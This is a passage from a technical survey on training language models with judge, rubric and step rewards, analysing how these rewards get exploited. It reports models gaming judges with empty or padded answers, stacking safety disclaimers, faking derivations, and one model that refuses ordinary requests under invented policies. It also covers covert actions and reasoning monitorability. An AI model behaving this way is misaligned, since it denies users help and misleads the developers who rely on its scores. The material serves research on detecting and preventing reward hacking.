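*VULPO* counters the drift towards "safe" by multiplying the advantages on vulnerable functions by a weight w greater than 1. Under a simple verdict reward without this weight, always answering "safe" earns a higher reward when f > h, where f is the false-alarm rate and h is the hit rate. The weight changes this condition to f > w·h, so if w is 2, the false-alarm rate has to be more than twice the hit rate.

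A second weight depends on how many of the eight rollouts were right. It is about 1 when half were right, higher when fewer were and lower when more were. *VULPO* also drops the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Without that division, very hard and very easy problems lose influence, and the second weight restores it only for the very hard ones.

The table shows results with and without the two weights. P-Pass@8 is the share of function pairs for which at least one of eight pairs of responses is fully correct.

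| Weighting | P-Pass@1 | P-Pass@8 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.91% | 44.87% | 36.67% |
| Vulnerable functions only | 20.58% | 47.21% | 38.52% |
| Hard problems only | 20.13% | 46.19% | 37.33% |
| Both | 22.60% | 53.91% | 40.09% |

On P-Pass@1, the weights add 0.67 and 0.22 points separately but 2.69 together. The paper gives no margins of error, and with 985 pairs, chance could account for about a point, so the separate gains are too small to interpret. The combined gain is probably real, but repeated runs showing the same interaction would make it more convincing. Weighting vulnerable functions too heavily made results worse.

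The full system slightly outscored DeepSeek-V3.1 (22.50%), a model about 150 times larger. It also raised more false alarms. When the paper's categories are added up, the share of flaws found rose from 17% after SFT to 28% after further training, and the share of patched functions in which the model reported the old flaw rose from 5% to 12%. A higher weight on vulnerable functions would be expected to have this effect.

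Another experiment removed parts of the reward. Performance was worst and least stable when the reward depended only on the verdict. Rewarding the model for finding the right place helped somewhat, and rewarding it for identifying the cause helped most. This supports judging the explanation, although here too the evaluation measures whether the cause is right.

### Judges that accept empty answers

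Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them even though it had the reference answer.

They then gave ten such empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 67% of the time, LLaMA3-70B 81%, GPT-4o 15% and GPT-o1 6%. These models date from 2024, and newer judges may do better. But Qwen2.5-72B's poor result would have been hard to predict from an ordinary accuracy test, since it agreed with human verdicts on normal responses at a kappa of 0.88. Such tests use responses that models typically write, but a model trained with reinforcement learning can produce responses that no tester thought to include.

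The cues can be more elaborate when the judge has no reference. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's scores on general requests, then trained other models against these judges. When the judge gave its score immediately, the trained models earned nearly perfect rewards while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept falling. This happened with judges of every size up to 14 billion parameters, but it took longer with larger ones.

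Judges that reasoned before scoring did not solve the problem, although GPT-OSS-120B also gave high scores to the models trained against them. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B. In every response, the model refused an ordinary request, cited an invented policy that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. The judges used to train this model had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as well as its scores, so they may have picked up its blind spots too.

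### What reduces the problem

*Larger judges* are not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with fairly few wrongful passes, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty responses. Accuracy still matters. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Further improvements in accuracy can add little, though, as when a far more accurate answer checker raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

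*Changing the prompt* sometimes helps a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the reference answer and the response, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses to grade-school problems fell from 88% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question starts solving it and then compares its own answer with the reference. On open-ended questions, where the judge often needs the question, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a vote over five verdicts reduced the average rate for the 72-billion-parameter judge but more than tripled it for the 7-billion-parameter one.

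*A separate judge for evaluation* can show whether the model has learned to please one particular grader. *VULPO*'s score barely changed, from 22.60% to 22.32%, when Qwen3.5-122B replaced GPT-OSS-120B as the final judge, and the two judges agreed at a kappa of 0.81. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come from a quirk of GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges could still be making the same errors. Liu and colleagues' refusing model also beat the comparison model in about 90% of creative-writing tasks when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that a panel of nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

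*Retraining the judge* on the responses that fooled it is the most direct remedy. Zhao and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on this data accepted the empty responses 0.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% before any training. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone accepted 1.1%. But the extra examples also lowered the highest acceptance rate for any one response from 11.5% to 2.9%, which matters because a model in training needs to find only one response that fools the judge.

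Those figures come from fixed tests, but another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey retrained a judge and then used it in reinforcement learning. The average number of wrongful passes per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had previously collapsed did so again. A new search still found short strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining may not be enough for a long run.

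*Occasional use of a trusted checker* can limit the damage. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the perfect checker at one step in ten largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at one step in two. The models usually kept producing the cue and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Few explanation tasks have a perfect checker, but developers could have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts during training.

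A developer can also keep the judge out of reinforcement learning and use it once to filter examples for SFT. The student then copies a fixed set of explanations and cannot search for the judge's weaknesses. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, chose SFT for vulnerability detection partly because they consider outcome-only rewards unstable and easy to hack. Their filter removes explanations with wrong answers but can keep unsound ones with right answers. *VULPO* deals with that problem by using its judge to filter the SFT examples by cause, and then uses the judge again as a reward.

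### The explanation shown and the private reasoning

Many reasoning models write a private chain of thought before their visible response. A developer can send the judge the visible explanation, the private reasoning or both. *VULPO*'s grading prompt calls the text it grades the "candidate analysis", which could mean any of these. If the user needs a correct explanation, judging the visible one is enough. GRPO still applies the resulting advantage to the private tokens, but the judge doesn't see them, so their wording can't directly affect the score.

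Developers also read a model's private reasoning to check for misbehavior, and rewarding or penalizing the content of that reasoning can make it less informative. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally graded some models' private reasoning and had found no clear reduction in how useful the reasoning was for monitoring. The company expects that enough of this pressure would make the reasoning less useful, and it still aims not to grade private reasoning during reinforcement learning.

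## Scoring against written criteria

A judge that compares an explanation with a reference has to decide which points matter and how much. With a specification reward, the criteria are written before training starts, usually by another language model. They list what a good response to the problem must contain, and the judge checks each item. This makes the judge's task easier and its verdicts easier to inspect, but the model in training can earn reward for anything on the list and isn't penalized for faults the list omits.

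### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They gave each question and its reference answer to GPT-4o or o3-mini and asked for 7 to 20 items that a judge could check without expert knowledge. The model also labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and these labels determined the items' weights in training.

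One of the questions is about a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? The standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but correcting too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. In shortened form, the rubric is:

| Item | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
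| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows how the formula gives 780, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis needing caution | Optional | 0.3 |
| Does not give the full dose without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | 0.9 |

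The simplest way to combine the verdicts is a weighted average,

R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of item j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. The weights here add up to 5.3. A one-line response that recommends 150 units satisfies the dose item and avoids the pitfall, for a reward of 1.9/5.3 = 0.36. Now suppose another response applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780 units. A strict judge gives it 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. A lenient judge might also pass the two items that it half satisfies, by showing the calculation without the lower dose and by mentioning severe acidosis without the caution. Its reward is then 2.7/5.3 = 0.51, and GRPO will prefer the dangerous answer to the safe one.

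A gate prevents this by making some credit conditional. The vulnerability checklist described earlier, for example, counts the quoted line and the trigger only if the type of flaw is right. Alternatively, the judge can weigh the items itself. In what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The developer no longer has to choose numerical weights, but can't see how much each item contributed.

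A label reward is a rubric with one item, "the final answer is correct". A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes a system that combines the two, checking answers on closed problems and scoring open-ended ones with rubrics, and reports that the combination did better than either reward alone.

### One document for all problems

A developer can also write one document and have the judge apply it to every problem, instead of writing criteria for each one. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) did this with safety policies. A model first answered prompts with the relevant policy included in the prompt, and a judge also given the policy selected the best responses. SFT on these responses, with the policy removed from the prompt, taught the model to recall the rules in its private reasoning. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the judge scored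 responses against the policy without access to the private reasoning.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research used the same method with a short set of principles against covert behaviour. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model's outputs also became more likely to include remarks that it might be in a test, which may account for part of the drop. Other developers have split the shared document into parts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions QA-LIGN, a system that turns a constitution, or list of general principles, into separate questions for the judge.

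A shared document suits rules that are the same everywhere, such as a ban on helping with weapons. People can review one document far more carefully than 20,000 rubrics, and it covers prompts nobody anticipated. But no general document specifies that this patient should get about 150 units. Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed list of four items, which required every response to be correct, complete, concise and helpful. The model trained on it did worse than those trained on rubrics written for each question.

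General items are also easier to exploit. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy "well organised" on every prompt by opening each answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the content. Rubrics written for single problems often contain general items too, so the difference between the two kinds of rubric is partly one of degree.

### How much the rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with simpler rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. In one set of runs, they trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested on 1,000 others. HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, with grading criteria written by physicians. The simplest reward was the judge's overall rating of the response. The table gives the HealthBench scores.

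| | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The judge sees the reference in the top row, while only the model that writes the rubric sees it in the bottom row. Either kind of help adds about 8 points, and a rubric adds about 4 more when a reference is already available. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method was significantly better than rating against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts, which could easily be chance. Rubrics based on references did about as well as rubrics written by physicians (34.8%), while SFT on expert answers reached only 20.4%.

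For their main models, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over the plain rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which gives models trained on rubrics an advantage. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the results, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well in training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model improved.

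The weights seem to matter less than the content. The full rubric scored 37.2%, compared with 34.9% using only the essential items and 38.8% without the importance labels. Removing the pitfalls changed nothing, which Gunjal and colleagues suggest is because a generator can't easily predict which mistakes a model will make. Implicit aggregation did better overall than the weighted average.

Rubrics also helped most when the judge was weak. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the trained model scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a judge twice that size, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%, so the benefit doesn't fall steadily as judges get larger.

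### Rubrics for right answers with bad reasoning

In medicine, rubrics provide a reward where no answer check exists. Mathematics problems have checkable answers, but checking only the answer also rewards unsound solutions, and Mang and colleagues used rubrics to address this. They first catalogued how a four-billion-parameter model, trained by rewarding only final answers, reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate categories from 680 solutions to 170 problems, and four annotators with advanced training in mathematics checked and counted the cases.

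| Kind of unsound correct answer | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 for both | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a rule on n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for all n | 21 |
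| Miracle steps | Solves a wrong equation to get −827, then writes 73, the right answer, on the next line | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes without proof that the largest triangle is equilateral, which it is | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

These errors differ a lot in seriousness. A student may lose one mark for not checking that x isn't zero, but a miracle step means the answer didn't come from the written solution.

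The model may produce miracle steps by jumping to a memorized answer when its derivation fails. In the earlier test, where the model had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely direct answers for 83% of the problems on which it had produced a miracle step. For the other kinds of unsound answer, the figure was 63%. Mang and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Some problems may also have answers that are easier to approximate or guess.

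Larger models made similar mistakes. Mang and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 a set of 32 problems on which the small model's correct answers had all relied on unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The o4-mini figure may be too high because its solutions were so brief that annotators found them hard to assess.

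#### Building the grader

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. A typical scheme might give one point for stating a strategy, six for carrying it out and three for connecting the results to the conclusion. Its instructions required criteria that apply to any valid method and describe observable actions, such as "correctly writes the distance formula". They also banned vague terms such as "rigor". Mang and colleagues dropped problems where Gemini's own solution disagreed with the answer key.

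Gemini then scored a large set of solutions against these schemes, and a four-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce its scores. This grader first went through SFT and then reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

The rubric grader detected correct answers with unsound reasoning at an F1 of 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a four-billion-parameter model that used the six categories but no rubric, and 0.381 for an existing model that scores individual steps. Only the rubric grader had trained on Gemini's scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the rubrics. Having Gemini score solutions directly, without rubrics, would help separate the two effects, but Mang and colleagues considered it too expensive.

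The grader detected unsound reasoning best when every score below 10 counted as a sign of it. Among correct answers, 17.6% of those with the full 10 points still had unsound reasoning, compared with 98.2% of those with 0.

#### Training against it

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps, one with a reward for the final answer and one with the rubric grader's score. Their main measure, Verified Pass@1024, resembles CoT-Pass@K in counting a solution only if its final answer is correct and a judge accepts its reasoning. With Gemini as the judge, the answer-trained model scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME and the rubric-trained model scored 62.6%. On ordinary Pass@1024, which checks only the final answer, they scored 57.9% and 83.9%, so the rubrics also helped the model find more correct answers.

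The AIME has only 30 problems, and a measure with so many attempts is sensitive to the checker's mistakes. In a sample that people reviewed, Gemini accepted 9 of 304 unsound solutions, or about 3%. If a model produces 100 unsound solutions with the right answer to one problem, and Gemini's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Both scores are therefore probably too high. But the errors don't obviously favour the rubric-trained model, since eight of the nine solutions accepted by mistake came from the other model.

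The mix of errors changed too. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the rubric-trained model writes longer solutions, with more chances to make them. In one example, it solved the problem correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake while checking its work.

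These counts leave out solutions that Gemini gave a perfect score under the rubric. Training pushes the model towards perfect scores, so more of its remaining errors could be in the uncounted solutions, and miracle steps may have fallen less than the counts suggest. Gemini was also too strict at times, since people judged 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged to be sound. It was about equally strict with both models.

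Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the grader and then verified the results. If it misses a type of faulty argument, the rubric may not cover it, the grader won't penalize it and the evaluation won't count it. The human review offers some protection but covers far fewer solutions than the main evaluation. The grader also stayed fixed while the model changed, and Mang and colleagues worry that it could undervalue unfamiliar but valid approaches.

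### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

To measure this exploitation, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Throughout training, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

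#### When the judge is wrong

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the training judge had just begun to accept and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent new progress was false by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Larger models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, showed about the same increase under the weak judge.

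The pattern was similar on HealthBench. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the model trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%. Nothing in the weak judge's own scores indicated the decline.

The judges mostly made ordinary reading mistakes. In 36% of 53,447 mistaken passes, an item had several requirements and the response met only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions for both.

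The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of responses graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the strong judge's new passes, but some of those passes may therefore have been correct.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the decline without a panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how likely the model was to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. In the same experiment, the untrained model satisfied 75% of the medical rubric by weight when the criteria were in its prompt, while the model trained with the weak judge never exceeded 38% without them. The model can therefore already do much of what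 the rubrics require, but omits it when it isn't given the criteria.

#### When the rubric is incomplete

A better judge can't penalize a fault that isn't in the rubric. Panel members using the rubric preferred the response of the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%.

In the comparison without a rubric, the judges rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The instructions probably affected these ratings somewhat, because judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice but not neutral.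 On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In a separate evaluation with GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the remaining problem to what the rubrics cover. They had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 medical prompts. Items that require something to be present, such as a fact, a warning or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require something to be absent, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest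 increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer.

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at different points in training. Longer responses satisfied more presence items (correlation 0.53) but not more absence items (−0.005). They also contained more claims and more incorrect claims.

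The imbalance is a plausible cause, because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every possible error. However, all the runs used the same kind of rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better balance would have prevented the decline, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained only one model in each condition.

### Penalties and gates

The obvious remedy is to add rubric items for known faults. According to Yang and colleagues, RIFL appends the same penalty items to every rubric. Its developers had seen models add long self-assessments to sway the judge. Such items can only cover faults that somebody has noticed. The pitfall items in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics made no difference to the score. When items are combined in a weighted sum, a model can also offset a penalty by satisfying other items.

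*CARE* (2026) makes that impossible by multiplying the ordinary reward by the verdict on each anti-hacking item, which is 1 or 0, so a single violation reduces the whole reward to zero. This also makes the reward more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a rubric has five such items and the judge has an independent 4% chance of wrongly failing a good response on each, the response gets zero reward in 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, of cases.

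*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the weighted sum itself causes much of the damage. It gates small groups of items, so a response earns a group's weight only if it satisfies every item in that group. For a medical question, one group might cover ruling out an emergency and another the tests to order.

Suppose a group has two easy items that the model satisfies 90% of the time and a hard one that it satisfies 20% of the time, all independent and equally weighted. In a weighted sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the group's average reward. With the gate, the same improvement adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 for an easy item and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for the hard one, so the model gains most from improving on the item it usually fails.

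The paper's full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care. The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B after medical training. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is scored on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

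| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same items in gated groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. Gating identically worded items recovered about a third of that loss, which is good evidence that how the items are combined matters. Shortening responses by 42% recovered almost none of it, so the decline isn't simply a penalty for long answers. But a single overall score, with no gates, did as well as ProRubric. In all the better rewards, no item earns credit alone, which may also be why implicit aggregation worked better for Gunjal and colleagues.

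Before training, the researchers tested what the weighted sum encourages by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. With the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward. With ProRubric, naming an item without discussing it added 2.2 points, and recommending the unnecessary test subtracted 5.8.

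Every reward in the table still left appropriateness well below the untrained model's 54.1. Some of that model's lead comes from cautious answers that omit most of what the detailed criteria require. But credit still adds up across groups of criteria, so longer responses can earn more reward, and ProRubric's responses averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Using fewer groups of criteria would weaken this incentive, but it would also produce more groups of rollouts with identical rewards. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the sampled rollout groups had identical rewards.

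The damage also depends on the task. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The paper does not explain the improvement in writing. In science, regrouping the items without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording also mattered there.

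### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric has the same weaknesses at every training step, and the model can exploit them. Some developers therefore compare responses during training and add criteria for new faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training. This avoids changing the reward partway through, but it can miss habits that the model only develops later.

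Yang and colleagues found that just changing which rubric items count can help. Their method ignores a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's items at every training step. All the rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining items, because GRPO compares their scores with one another. A trick that satisfies one generic item gets no reward on the steps that leave that item out, while a response that is better in many ways usually keeps its advantage.

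They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the results on other benchmarks. Late in training, randomly dropping half the items raised the average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on a difficult part of HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. The models' best scores during training were much closer, at 31.2% and 31.5% on HealthBench and 67.5% and 69.8% on ResearchQA, so random dropping mostly slows the later decline. A developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less from it, but finding that point with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, costs about 20 times as much per token as grading with GPT-4o-mini.

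Dropping 60% of the items made the HealthBench result slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining items covered too little of what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the items that best separated the rollouts produced an even worse result, 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suspect that these are often the items the model is learning to exploit.

Near-duplicates weaken the method. If two items test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear on only 25% of steps, and on the rest at least one still rewards the trick. Grouping similar items and dropping them together removes both on 50% of steps, and this improved the results at every model size. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the late decline in runs without dropping appeared in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

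## Scoring each reasoning step

The rubric methods above still give each response a single score. A step reward scores each reasoning step, so training can make the sound steps in a response more likely and the faulty ones less likely. Step rewards also give the model new ways to earn reward, because it controls the number and content of the steps.

### From a score to the tokens of a step

A program first has to find where each step begins and ends. The simplest way is to make the model write in a fixed format. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on a new line, and Xie and colleagues ask for a numbered heading before each step. *GRPO-VPS* divides text without a fixed format by finding the tokens where the model was least sure what to write next, since these often mark a decision. It places the boundaries so that each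 segment contains about the same number of these tokens. In its tests, this worked better than cutting every response into six equal parts.

Training can use the scores in two ways. A common method puts each step's reward on the step's last token, and the algorithm credits every token with the rewards that come after it. A high score for step 3 then also strengthens steps 1 and 2, which led to it. Xie and colleagues and *GRPO-VPS* instead add a step's score only to the advantage of that step's tokens. This is more precise, but a step that prepares for a later success gets credit for it only if the step's own score already reflects it.

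### Where the scores come from

The most direct way to score reasoning steps is to have people label them. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Labelers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Labeling obvious mistakes does little to improve a grader, so the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that their current grader rated highly.

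A step grader, usually called a process reward model in papers, was trained on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the grader picked the solution with the highest product of step probabilities. Its pick was right on 78.2% of the problems. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 solutions each, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

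This is evidence about choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the solver by reinforcement learning, which would be a harder test because a solver in training can adapt to the grader's mistakes. In one of the problems the grader got wrong, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, in the same five colours. Alice puts a random ball in Bob's bag, and Bob then returns a random ball. The grader accepted a solution that counted five ways to end with matching bags but overlooked that Bob always has two balls of the right colour to choose from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a step grader rewards steps that merely look plausible, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

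In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that step and final-answer supervision gave similar results on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues, who later found an advantage for step labels, attribute the difference to scale, since the advantage in their data grew with the number of labels.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, December 2023) replaced the labelers with computed scores. To score a step, the method has a model continue the solution from that point several times and checks the final answers. The soft score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard score is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. A step grader trained on these scores can rate new solutions without generating continuations.

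The hard score agreed with human judgment on 86% of 160 steps when each step had four continuations, but agreement fell when there were more continuations. A continuation can recover from a wrong step or reach the answer by luck. If 10% of continuations from a wrong step do so, the step has a 34% chance of passing with four continuations (1 − 0.9⁴) and a 57% chance with eight. The score also depends on the model that writes the continuations. If a problem is too hard for that model, a correct first step gets a zero.

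When Wang and colleagues used their step grader for reinforcement learning, Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones. With a grader that scored only the whole response, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards therefore helped, but they were compared with another learned grader rather than with checking the answer directly, the method that later became standard.

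Before reinforcement learning, when the grader picked from the solver's 256 solutions to each harder problem, its picks were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the most common answer. After reinforcement learning, the grader's picks were less accurate than the most common answer, at 41.1% compared with 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original grader was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

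*GRPO-VPS* needs neither a separate grader nor continuations, only the probability that the model gives the known correct answer after each segment. The score for segment k is the change in that probability,

ΔC_k = C_k − C_{k−1}

and the advantage of the segment's tokens is

A_k = (r − mean) + 1.2 ΔC_k

where r is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. A segment in a right rollout that raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.3 gets 0.75 + 0.24 = 0.99, while one that lowers it from 0.3 to 0.15 gets 0.75 − 0.18 = 0.57. In a wrong rollout, a segment that raises the probability by 0.3 gets −0.25 + 0.36 = +0.11, so training strengthens it although the response failed.

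This score measures whether a step raises the model's probability of giving the right answer, not whether the step is valid. A miracle step that jumps to a remembered answer would score very well. *GRPO-VPS* compares its scores with Lightman and colleagues' human labels and reports F1 values of 0.75 to 0.80, with precision of about 0.74 to 0.77. About 73% of the steps in the full set of labels are correct. If the sample is similar and the F1 refers to correct steps, calling every step correct would give a precision of 0.73, only slightly lower than reported, and an F1 of 0.84, which is higher than reported.

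The remaining source of step scores is a judge with a rubric. Each score refers to a written criterion, which gives the reason for it. The judge can penalize a step that leads towards the right answer by a bad route, but it can also misread a step or apply a criterion to the wrong one.

### Why DeepSeek stopped using step graders

DeepSeek researchers had helped write *Math-Shepherd*, but in January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* listed step graders among the company's unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And like other learned graders, step graders are vulnerable to reward hacking and take extra resources to retrain.

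The paper agrees that step graders are good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results. But it reports that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small compared with the extra computation. It gives no figures, and adds that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. Two of the three reasons apply to any step reward, but the one about hacking depends partly on how the algorithm combines the scores.

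### Padding and the weakest step

Suppose each step gets a score from 0 to 1 and the reward is the sum. A good solution in four steps, each scoring 0.9, earns 3.6. If the model adds six harmless restatements that also score 0.9, it earns 9.0. If it also adds a step with a fatal error that scores 0, the total is still 9.0.

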